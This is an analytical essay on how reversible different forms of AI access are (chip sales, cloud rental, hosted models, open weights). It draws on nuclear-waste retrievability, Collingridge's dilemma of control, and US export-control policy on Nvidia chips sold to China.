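# Reversibility as a criterion for deciding who gets access to AI, and how

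## What it means for access to AI to be reversible

Access to artificial intelligence is reversible to the extent that whoever gave it can later take it back. Companies and governments decide who may use a powerful AI system while they know little about what users will do with it, and some of those decisions turn out badly. The harm from a bad decision depends partly on the form of access. A provider can close a user's account, but it cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have copied. Reversibility is therefore a possible criterion for choosing between forms of access.

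### The four access routes

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the largest models need many specialised chips working together. Access can therefore mean access to chips or access to a model. The provider of either can hand it over, or keep it and let other people use it remotely, which makes four access routes.

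A buyer of AI chips can install them wherever it chooses and use them to train or run any model until they wear out. The seller has no further control over the chips unless the contract or the chips' design provides for it.

In cloud rental, the owner keeps the chips and the customer pays a fee to use them over a network. The customer has only an account and any files it has copied to its own computers. Those files can include the finished weights of a model it trained on the rented chips, which it can keep after the rental ends.

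A hosted model stays on its operator's servers. People use it through an app or connect their own software to it through a programming interface (API). They send it questions and documents and receive only answers.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, usually called open weights, anyone who downloads them has a complete copy to run, alter and pass on without contacting the developer again. A licence may forbid some uses and give the developer grounds to sue, but the developer has no way to switch the model off.

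Someone can also combine these routes, for example by running downloaded weights on rented chips. If the owner of the chips ends the rental, the user loses the computing power but keeps the model.

### Stopping use, recovering the goods, undoing the effects

Suppose a chip maker learns that a customer is using its chips to design missiles. If the maker could disable the chips remotely, it would stop further use. If it got the chips back, the customer could no longer repair or resell them. Neither step would erase the missile designs the customer had already finished. Calling access "reversible" can mean that the provider can stop further use, recover what it provided, or undo the results of past use, and a provider may be able to do one of these without the others.

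The operator of a hosted model can stop its use by refusing requests. The operator has little to recover because the weights never left its servers, though users keep the answers they have already received. Someone who has published a model's weights can delete the posting, which ends downloads from that page, but people who already have the file can still use it.

Undoing effects is the hardest of these. In *Reversible Experiments*, the philosopher of technology Bergen (2015) calls a technology reversible if a society can stop developing and deploying it further and can also undo its undesirable consequences. Because nobody can literally go back in time, he ranks four practical substitutes by how close they come to doing so. Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the surrounding system recover on its own. Reconstruction also removes the source, but people then have to rebuild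 what it damaged. Containment leaves the source in place and shields potential victims from it. Compensation pays the victims where even containment fails.

Ending a user's access to AI belongs at the start of this list because it removes or reduces a source of harm, but it doesn't repair damage already done. If an attacker has used a hosted model to break into a company's computers, the company still has to rebuild its systems after the attacker's account is closed. If the model's weights are already in circulation, defenders are mostly limited to containment, such as fixing the software flaws that the model can find.

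### Collingridge and the case for correctable decisions

The preference for reversible decisions is older than the debate about AI. Its best-known advocate is David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviews his argument and later writers' responses to it. Collingridge observed a problem now called the dilemma of control, or the Collingridge dilemma. Society can steer a technology most easily while it is new, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its harms to justify intervening. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is entrenched and "control has become costly and slow".

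Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as an unavoidable part of human judgement, and he rejected the idea that a decision is rational only if its maker can fully justify it in advance. A decision-maker can still arrange to discover mistakes early and correct them at little cost. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can know that cost beforehand, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them loses less money. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, and he favoured systems of many small units over a few very large ones, accepting that this sacrifices economies of scale.

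Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A data centre full of purchased chips shows most of these signs, but a file of published weights shows hardly any, since copying it costs almost nothing. Yet published weights are the hardest of the four things to take back, because copies spread so widely. Collingridge was mainly worried about a different problem, commitments too big to abandon. A later article in the UCLA Law Review, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, suits the case of weights better. It separates knowledge about a technology from control over it, and counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the issues where managing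 risk has proved harder.

Genus and Stirling think Collingridge deserves more attention, but their main criticism concerns who does the correcting. He wanted the people whom technology policy usually leaves out to share power, and would even have given each interest group a veto. But he did not explain how to identify the affected people in advance, or how they could influence organisations much stronger than they are. This gap is serious for AI, because a provider that can withdraw a service has power over everyone who depends on it. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between taking small, correctable steps and addressing problems such as climate change, which seem to call for fast, sweeping action.

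Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects that even when a decision is kept easy to correct, someone has to monitor the results, errors still do damage, and correction takes time. If so, a provider that wants reversibility has to accept these burdens and needs some estimate of its option value, meaning what it is worth to be able to change a decision after learning more.

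### Reversibility as a design requirement: nuclear waste

Governments have already tried to write this preference into engineering specifications for burying radioactive waste. The most dangerous waste from nuclear power stays hazardous for many thousands of years. The prevailing plan is to bury it several hundred metres down in stable rock and eventually seal the site, so that its safety no longer depends on anyone looking after it.

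Before 1990 the French authorities regarded irreversible burial of radioactive waste as the best solution. According to Barthe's history of French waste policy, they struggled to find sites, and the resulting local conflicts made the matter a national political issue. *Retrieval of High Level Waste for the Cigéo Project* (Bosgiraud, Dumont and colleagues, 2016), written by engineers at the French waste agency Andra about its planned repository, describes the legal steps that followed. An act of 1991 provided for the study of both reversible and irreversible designs. In December 1998 the government decided to pursue only reversible ones. An act of June 2006 made a reversible deep repository the reference solution and set the period of reversibility at 100 years or more. According to a document of the Assemblée nationale, that act bars the state from licensing a repository that does not guarantee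 reversibility.

The law later defined reversibility, in the text published by the Assemblée nationale, as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. Soulier Avocats' *Conformité du stockage des déchets radioactifs à la Constitution* reports that opponents went to court because the law guaranteed nothing beyond the first hundred years. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) nevertheless counted reversibility among the guarantees that protect future generations. Andra applied for its licence in January 2023, and the nuclear safety authority has since adopted its opinion on the application, according to the Assemblée nationale.

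The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012), the product of a four-year project with 15 countries, uses "reversibility" for the ability to go back on a decision or change direction, and "retrievability" for the ability to bring buried waste out again. Usage still varies. *Retrievability considerations for geological disposal*, a paper from CoRWM, the British government's advisers on radioactive waste, uses "reversibility" to mean recovering material by reversing the steps used to put it in place. The agency's distinction applies well to AI, because a developer that regrets publishing a model can reverse its decision and stop publishing, but it can't retrieve the copies already released.

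The Nuclear Energy Agency drew up a six-stage scale to show how retrieving nuclear waste gets harder over time. Its *Compréhension internationale des notions de réversibilité des décisions et récupérabilité des déchets* (2011), a leaflet for public discussion, describes what retrieval requires at each stage.

| Stage | Where the waste is | What retrieval takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a surface store | Ordinary handling, for which the store's design provides |
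| 2 | In an open disposal cell underground | Running the emplacement backwards |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Preparatory work underground first |
| 4 | In a sealed zone of the repository | Digging out the access galleries again |
| 5 | In a closed repository | New shafts or tunnels from the surface, possibly with new supporting facilities |
| 6 | In the repository in the distant future, in decaying packages | Mining techniques |

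As waste moves down the table, retrieving it becomes more expensive, and safety depends less on people guarding and maintaining the site. Easy retrieval and continuing human control go together, and the same is true of access to AI. The operator of a hosted model can cut users off because it runs the servers every day, and it must keep running them.

The comparison with nuclear waste fails for published weights, at the bottom of the table. The Nuclear Energy Agency treats retrieval as a matter of degree, always possible with enough money and effort. This works for buried waste because it stays together in a small, known volume. The publisher of model weights does not know where all the copies are, and recovering one leaves the others as useful as before.

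Andra's engineers also found that a plan for retrieving packages can miss problems that testing reveals. Their design places 30 to 50 steel packages, each weighing two to three tonnes, in a horizontal steel-lined tunnel 80 to 100 metres long. In 2014 they began testing a retrieval robot on a rig that reproduced the heat and damp of a tunnel, with temperatures up to 90°C and a salt spray. The robot could pull the packages out, but the heat forced the engineers to change its cameras twice. The corrosion of 1.5 millimetres of steel also produced flakes of rust about 5 millimetres thick, which piled up near the tunnel entrance and threatened to jam the radiation door. The team decided to build a second robot for cleaning. Bosgiraud and colleagues regard the results as satisfactory, which seems fair, but nobody had identified the rust problem at the design stage. An AI provider that has never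 practised cutting off a large customer is likewise relying on an untested plan.

The Nuclear Energy Agency also advises managers to agree in advance on when they will reconsider a decision and by what criteria, since an improvised reversal looks arbitrary and breeds mistrust. It adds that "the ability to retrieve is not an excuse for moving forward" when a project's long-term safety remains unproven. That rule applies only partly to AI. A repository has to be safe after its keepers have gone, while the operator of a hosted model is still there and can reasonably count its power to withdraw the model as one safeguard. Withdrawal cannot prevent harm that is complete before anyone notices.

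Bergen doubts that the waste programmes achieve what they promise. Officials want the waste to be retrievable partly because future technology may render it harmless and because a repository may perform worse than expected. Both reasons become more relevant with time, but retrieval also becomes harder. Bergen also argues that the United States has lost much of its practical freedom to choose another method, even though it has no working repository for civil waste, because decades of research, regulation and official commitment have favoured burial and left the alternatives with little support. He concedes that no one can show what would have happened had a better method been available. Still, his history suggests that keeping the technical means to stop may not be enough, because an organisation's contracts, plans and habits can make stopping very hard.

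### Reversibility as a value for AI systems

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, applied the idea to AI in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023). He points out that AI systems can adapt their behaviour to their surroundings without human intervention, so a system designed to be fair or to respect privacy may lose those qualities as it changes. He therefore proposes "meta-values", which constrain how a system may evolve. Reversibility is one of them, along with adaptability, transparency and accountability. A system could, for example, store versions of itself so that people can return to an earlier one, as they do with software updates. Designers would have to make these constraints immutable, or the system might lose them too.

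He leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list, because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and is more likely to change. His demand for reversibility covers the system and its history, but he considers it unrealistic to ask that all the consequences of using AI be reversible.

Rolling a system back to an earlier version is different from revoking access to it, because people can keep using the system after a rollback. Both require someone to control the copy that is running. The operator of a hosted model has that control and can replace a faulty version for all its users at once. A publisher of weights can release a better version, but people who have the faulty one may keep it, and they can also remove constraints that the designer meant to be permanent. The argument for rollback is strongest for systems that keep learning in use. When a model's weights stay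 fixed between releases, more of the surprises come from what people do with it.

Van de Poel's view of new technology as an experiment on society carries over more fully. Since nobody can foresee all the effects of a technology, he would ask whether a particular experiment is acceptable before asking whether the technology is. For access to AI, that means examining the terms on which a provider could end the experiment.

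### Six questions to put to any route

The word "reversible" covers too many different things to be enough for choosing between access routes. These questions separate it into points that a provider, or someone judging the provider, can check.

1. How many users can a revocation reach? An operator can refuse requests from every account on its servers. A chip seller may not know who holds its chips after a resale, and a publisher of weights may not know who has a copy.

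2. How fast does it work? Harm continues while the provider notices a problem, decides what to do and carries out the decision. A measure that takes effect in minutes is of limited use if detection takes months.

3. What do the users keep? Hardware, downloaded weights and saved answers can all outlast the access that produced them, and so can whatever the users have learned.

4. How selectively can the provider cut access? It may be able to stop one person or one kind of use, or it may have to choose between everyone and no one. A provider whose only tool also cuts off hospitals and schools will hesitate to use it.

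5. Who can order the revocation? The company may decide alone, or a government or court may compel it. The people who lose access may have a right to be heard, or they may learn of the decision when the service stops.

6. What does it take to restore access? A revocation can be a mistake too, and then it needs correcting like any other decision. Sometimes the provider only has to reopen accounts, as an operator can after withdrawing a hosted model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went through both withdrawal and restoration in 2026. In other cases the provider may need a new permit or a new delivery of hardware, and some users will have moved to a substitute in the meantime.

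## Checking what a seller of AI chips can take back

The seller of an AI chip keeps little control over it after delivery. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares the chip to a generator. A power company can cut off a customer, but a generator's maker can't control what the owner powers with it. Most of the evidence on chip sales concerns sales to China by Nvidia, the American market leader.

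For an ordinary sale, the six questions have mostly discouraging answers.

| Question | Answer for a chip sale |
|---|---|
| How many users can a revocation reach? | Known customers who want more chips, and no installed chip directly |
| How fast does it work? | At once for new orders, over years for chips already running |
| What do the users keep? | The chips, the installed software and everything they have made with them |
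| How selectively can the provider cut access? | By customer or country for new orders, hardly at all by type of use |
| Who can order it? | The seller or its government; the buyer's government can also block imports |
| What does it take to restore access? | Any licence required, a new delivery, and a buyer who still wants the chips |

### The levers left after delivery

The simplest thing a seller can do is refuse further orders. This matters to a developer that needs a bigger cluster for its next model, but it doesn't stop a model already running on the customer's existing chips. Those chips also become more valuable to an owner who can't buy more.

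Nvidia could also withhold updates to the software its chips depend on, which includes drivers and its programming platform, CUDA. The installed version would keep working, but the owner would lose security fixes and, in time, compatibility with new AI software. This might cripple a small company, but a large developer can write its own replacements and may get the updates through another customer.

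If a seller refused support and spare parts, the number of working chips would fall, but slowly. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models allows a rough estimate. During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 58.7% of them, or about 246, to the chips. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost 1.5% of its chips in 54 days, or about 10% in a year. Many such faults don't destroy the chip, so 10% is probably too high, unless chips fail much more often as they age. Even at 10% a year, an owner with no replacements would have 73% of the chips left after three years.

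The remaining control is the export licence, the only one aimed at how the buyer uses chips it already has. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set conditions for some sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the buyer to screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users based in China, Russia and several other countries, or owned by companies based there.

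A buyer that breaks these conditions risks losing future supplies, but only if someone detects the violation. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that US officials can audit compliance inside China. Owners can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and Chinese policy mixes civilian and military technology. The conditions probably restrain a large company that hopes to keep buying American chips, but a military laboratory using a front company has much less to lose.

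### The H20 and H200, April 2025 to December 2026

US policy on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, shows how these levers work. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the limits. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20.

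The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it lifted the restriction on condition that Nvidia share 15% of the revenue, as Just Security describes. The halt applied to new shipments. Chinese companies that already had H20s could go on using them throughout. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, acknowledged the problem that spring, speaking of a bipartisan concern about "what can happen to these GPUs once they are physically inside" China. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

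The administration went further in December 2025 and approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese buyers, a decision that AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) criticises. The BIS rule put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence for the H200, but would now judge each application on its merits. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to US customers. A US laboratory also had to test samples before export, so chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff on them.

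The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. But on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

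Beijing was the main obstacle by then. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum amount of domestic hardware. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August 2026. Each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

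Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping H200-generation chips to China under licence. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports that around 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. If all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would be 100,000, about a tenth of what their licences are thought to allow.

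Every effective restriction in this record worked by stopping chips before they reached the user, and China imposed the tightest one in 2026. US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington could no longer block the export of the 600,000 chips already there. If Beijing lifts its restriction, those chips can move to mainland data centres without another shipment from Nvidia.

Wrongly blocking a sale is also easier to reverse than wrongly allowing one. When the administration decided it had been wrong to block the H20, it could let sales resume within months, although Chinese companies by then had another reason to distrust American suppliers. If it decides it was wrong to allow H200 sales, it can stop further sales but cannot recall the chips already delivered.

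### Smuggled chips and chips in other countries

All of this assumes that the seller knows who has its chips. AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers took somewhere between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. The uncertainty about the number is part of the problem. Nvidia has to identify a chip's owner before it can refuse them support, and officials have no licence terms to enforce if nobody applied for a licence.

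Chinese companies can also use American chips outside China. ByteDance and Alibaba have used large numbers of them in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200. The article doesn't describe the signs, but it quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China, in which case the chips need not have been smuggled.

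A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to reach such chips after their sale. According to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or owned from China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure BIS uses for export control. BIS puts the H200 below 21,000 units, so crossing the threshold would take more than 570 of them.

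The rule also covers a later change of use. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and then starts serving a Chinese developer above the threshold, it may need a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

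Because the penalty is a refusal of future sales, the rule gives the US government leverage over a data centre company that plans to buy new chips every year. But an owner content with its current chips can ignore that threat for as long as they last, though it may face other legal risks.

### Location checks and licences that expire

Several proposals would build some control into the chip. The location check is the closest to becoming law. In the version based on timing, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the delay covers a round trip, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away.

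Suppose the owner has a licence to use a chip in Singapore. If the chip replies to a server there within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of the server. If a smuggler has taken it to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply will take at least 26 milliseconds. The smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the chip can't appear closer than it is unless someone extracts its key.

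Location checks are imprecise because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Tang and Tran estimate the accuracy of early versions at a few hundred miles, which is enough to tell Singapore from Hong Kong but can cause false alarms near borders. They value the checks mainly as a way to decide which chips inspectors should look for first. A chip that stops responding keeps computing, so someone still has to find it. A location check also cannot detect misuse by a licensed buyer in China, because the buyer's chips are where they are supposed to be.

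Nvidia has software that can report which country some of its chips are running in. As of February 2026, it appeared to work only on the Blackwell generation, so it would not have covered the H200. Nvidia stresses that the software can't disable a chip.

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, which would require such checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Periodic inspections would qualify, so the mechanism need not be technical. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that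 an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand. The objection is fair, but random visits would largely answer it.

Congressional leaders plan to attach the act and two other chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bills were not yet law at that point. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

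An expiring licence would go further than a location check, because it could stop a chip from working. Kulp and colleagues at RAND (2024) described a version called offline licensing. The chip runs only while it holds a valid licence signed with the issuer's secret key, and each licence covers a limited amount of use. The issuer can revoke access by declining to renew the licence. This would also work on smuggled chips, since they would need renewals.

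The length of the licence determines how fast revocation works. With 90-day licences that expire on different dates, chips would stop an average of 45 days after the decision to cut them off, and the last would stop after 90. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but a failure at the issuer would also disable innocent customers' chips sooner. The chip also needs a counter that its owner can't reset, and it must block older software that lacks the check. Owners who have the chip in hand and plenty of time are well placed to attack both. The committee's text of the Chip Security Act calls for proof of diversion but doesn't require a way to switch chips off, so expiring licences remain a proposal. They would do little about chips already sold without the necessary hardware.

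### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against remote shut-off in a company blog post. He wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He distinguished such a switch from monitoring software that the owner chooses to install.

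The security objection is serious for expiring licences. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down data centres that hospitals or banks rely on. The objection applies less to a location check that can only answer timed messages, although an attacker might still misuse a badly designed one.

The industry's statements make it less clear whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports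 that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Nvidia's existing software makes his account believable, at least for a country-level check on newer chips.

The objection about trust also has some support. Beijing has publicly warned about security risks in American chips, and Tang and Tran expect each added layer of monitoring to push foreign buyers towards hardware from their own countries. If enough of them leave, the United States loses influence as well as sales. But China was already limiting purchases of the H200 even though US law did not require the checks, so leaving them out would not necessarily win those customers back.

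### What ageing takes away

A buyer's position weakens over time even if the seller does nothing, because newer chips provide more computing for the same money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that computing performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 2.2 times as much computing after three years (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), so three-year-old chips provide about 46% of the computing that the same money would now buy. At 40% a year, the figure falls to 36%.

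This helps a government that wants to keep a rival from training the most advanced models, since the rival needs ever more old chips to keep up. But it is a slow and partial substitute for revocation. A chip that could run a dangerous model when it was sold can still run it three years later, and may run a more capable one, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware.

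Owners also have good reason to keep old chips running. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its own electricity costs about 7 cents an hour. Since the purchase price is already spent, the owner gains from running the chip as long as an hour of its work is worth more than the power, cooling and upkeep. Where space or electricity is scarce, replacing the chip sooner may be more profitable. Tang and Tran note that American data centres are already retiring H200s, but a retired chip can go to another buyer.

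Chinese owners have fewer replacements. AI Frontiers pointed out in December 2025 that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. If Congress bans Blackwell sales as well, the H200s already in China will be harder to replace and their owners will probably keep them longer.

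## Checking what a cloud provider can take back

A cloud provider keeps the chips, so it can stop a customer's work without recovering any hardware. This is the main advantage of renting out chips over selling them. The weakness is that the customer's results can leave the data centre over the same network connection that carries the customer's instructions in.

| Question | Answer for cloud rental |
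|---|---|
| How many users can a revocation reach? | Every account on the provider's own machines, but nobody who rents from another cloud |
| How fast does it work? | Within minutes of the decision, though discovering the misuse may take months |
| What do the users keep? | Whatever they have copied out, including models they trained |
| How selectively can the provider cut access? | By account, region or type of service, but by purpose only if it knows what the customer is doing |
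| Who can order it? | The provider, or a court or government with power over the provider |
| What does it take to restore access? | Reopening the account, if the provider has kept the files and still has chips free |

### How a provider ends service

A cloud customer logs in to an account, or its software presents a digital key. The provider's systems check the account's permissions before they start a machine, open a stored file or accept a new job. To end service, the provider cancels those permissions and shuts down the machines the account is running. It can then rent the chips to someone else.

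A large customer usually has many accounts, often one for each department or project, and the provider can disable one without touching the others. It can also switch off one type of service, such as AI tools, while leaving email running, or refuse the customer machines in one region while serving it in another. A chip seller has no controls this precise. But none of these measures separates good uses from bad ones within the same account. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) notes that providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means. A provider does know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which may be enough to recognise a large training run but not to tell what the model is for.

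Before service ends, the customer can copy its code, its data and any model it has trained. Code takes up little space, and most customers also keep it elsewhere. Data can take up thousands of terabytes and take days or weeks to move. Many contracts give a departing customer time to collect its files, and Microsoft's standard terms have allowed 90 days. A provider acting against a dangerous customer would rather freeze the files immediately, so it needs a contract that allows this.

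### Cutting off a 90-day training run

Suppose a customer rents a cluster for 90 days to train a model with 100 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 200 gigabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry them out of the data centre in under three minutes. A copy from which training can resume must also include the training program's working records. In a common set-up, such a copy is about 1.4 terabytes and takes about 19 minutes to transfer over the same connection. Developers routinely save these copies, called checkpoints, because chips fail during long runs.

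In this example, the work proceeds at a steady rate and the customer exports a checkpoint every night. After the cut-off, the customer finds a replacement cluster half the size of the original.

| Provider ends service on | Training completed | What the customer has | Time to finish on the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 11% | An early, weak version | 160 days |
| Day 60 | 67% | A usable model | 60 days |
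| Day 91 | 100% | The finished model | None |

A provider that acts on day 60 of a 90-day training run withholds a third of the computing but much less than a third of the model's quality, because later training brings smaller improvements. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) estimates that the part of a model's prediction error caused by limited training data is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28. After 10 days, that part of the error is about 85% larger than at the end of the run (9 to the power 0.28 is 1.85). After 60 days, it is only 12% larger. A checkpoint from the middle of a run performs somewhat worse than this suggests, because it lacks the phase of ever smaller adjustments with which developers usually finish, but the customer can run a short version of that phase on other chips.

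By day 91 the provider can only stop the customer from running the model on the provider's own machines. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the 200 gigabytes fit in the memory of two H200s. A single server rented elsewhere would be enough for private use, though serving millions of people would take many more.

These results depend on the customer exporting its checkpoints every night. If the customer keeps them only in the provider's storage, and the provider freezes that storage on day 60, the customer loses two months' work. A provider could try to ensure it has this power by forbidding exports or blocking large outgoing transfers, but few companies would train a valuable model there if they couldn't take it elsewhere.

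A customer who rents the cluster only to run a model may keep the model file and the answers produced so far, but it needs working chips for every additional hour of use. In a 90-day rental, a customer cut off on day 10 loses 80 days of use, and one cut off on day 60 loses 30. Revocation remains useful until the rental ends or the customer finds another cluster. With a training customer, by contrast, the provider has to make its checks before the run starts or in the first weeks, because a discovery in the third month comes too late to prevent much.

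### Renting chips to China instead of selling them

In August 2025, just after the revenue-sharing deal on the H20, RAND published an argument for renting chips to China rather than selling them. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), the version carried by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives three security reasons. First, the United States could shut off rented computing at any stage if a threat arose. Second, providers could check customers for links to the Chinese military, and customers would find it harder to pass access on to someone else. Third, "every renewal becomes a negotiation opportunity", whereas owners replace their chips only every three or four years. American companies would also earn twice, from selling the chips to cloud providers and from the rent.

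The argument about shutting off access is sound, although a Chinese developer that loses its rented cluster keeps the models it has finished. A developer that bought the chips would keep its finished models too, and would still have the means to train the next one, so renting is better than selling if reversibility is the only criterion.

The renewal argument is weaker than it looks. According to Tan, much of the new computing capacity in South-East Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it under contracts of five to seven years. Contracts that long come up for renewal less often than new chips are bought. Washington could insist on shorter contracts or a right to cancel, but providers that borrow to build data centres would probably charge more for the added risk.

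The commentary also compares renting with selling alone, whereas supporters of controls on cloud access want the United States to do neither. In Tan's account of their case, rented computing is good enough to train leading models and analyse intelligence, so a ban on sales achieves little if the same customers can rent. But some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, require chips where they are used, and for those the difference between renting and selling matters a great deal.

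### Clouds outside American control

The proposal is meant for American providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which the US government can compel. But much of the known renting takes place elsewhere. Tan cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider.

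A foreign company can still cut these customers off, but it earns money by serving them. Washington can threaten the company's future supply of chips, but this works slowly, for the same reasons that apply to chip sales. A foreign provider may also divert chips itself. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents computing to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips into China. If it did, the United States gave up control of those chips under an arrangement that looked like rental.

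A cluster of 2,300 Blackwell chips can do more than Tan suggests. Tan doubts that individual rentals are large enough to matter much, since that many chips could adapt a leading model but fall far short of what training a new one would take. This is right about the largest models of 2026, but DeepSeek trained a new model, V3, from scratch on fewer and slower chips. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 describes a main training run of less than two months on 2,048 H800s, an older Nvidia chip. V3 was among the best open-weight models when DeepSeek released it.

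The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres targets this kind of training. Its stated purpose is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). INF Tech's cluster would exceed the licensing threshold several times over. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption favours the providers Washington has most control over, which fits the case for renting.

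The rule's 90-day transition period for existing services is less suited to interrupting training. A customer that began a 90-day training run on the day the rule took effect would finish by the deadline and could leave with the complete model. To prevent this, the rule would need a shorter period for new runs, even if it gave existing services longer to close.

### Knowing who the customer is

A provider can revoke access selectively only if it knows who is behind each account. According to ABC News, the November rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries to identify their end users. Johnson adds that the checks must cover direct and indirect ownership.

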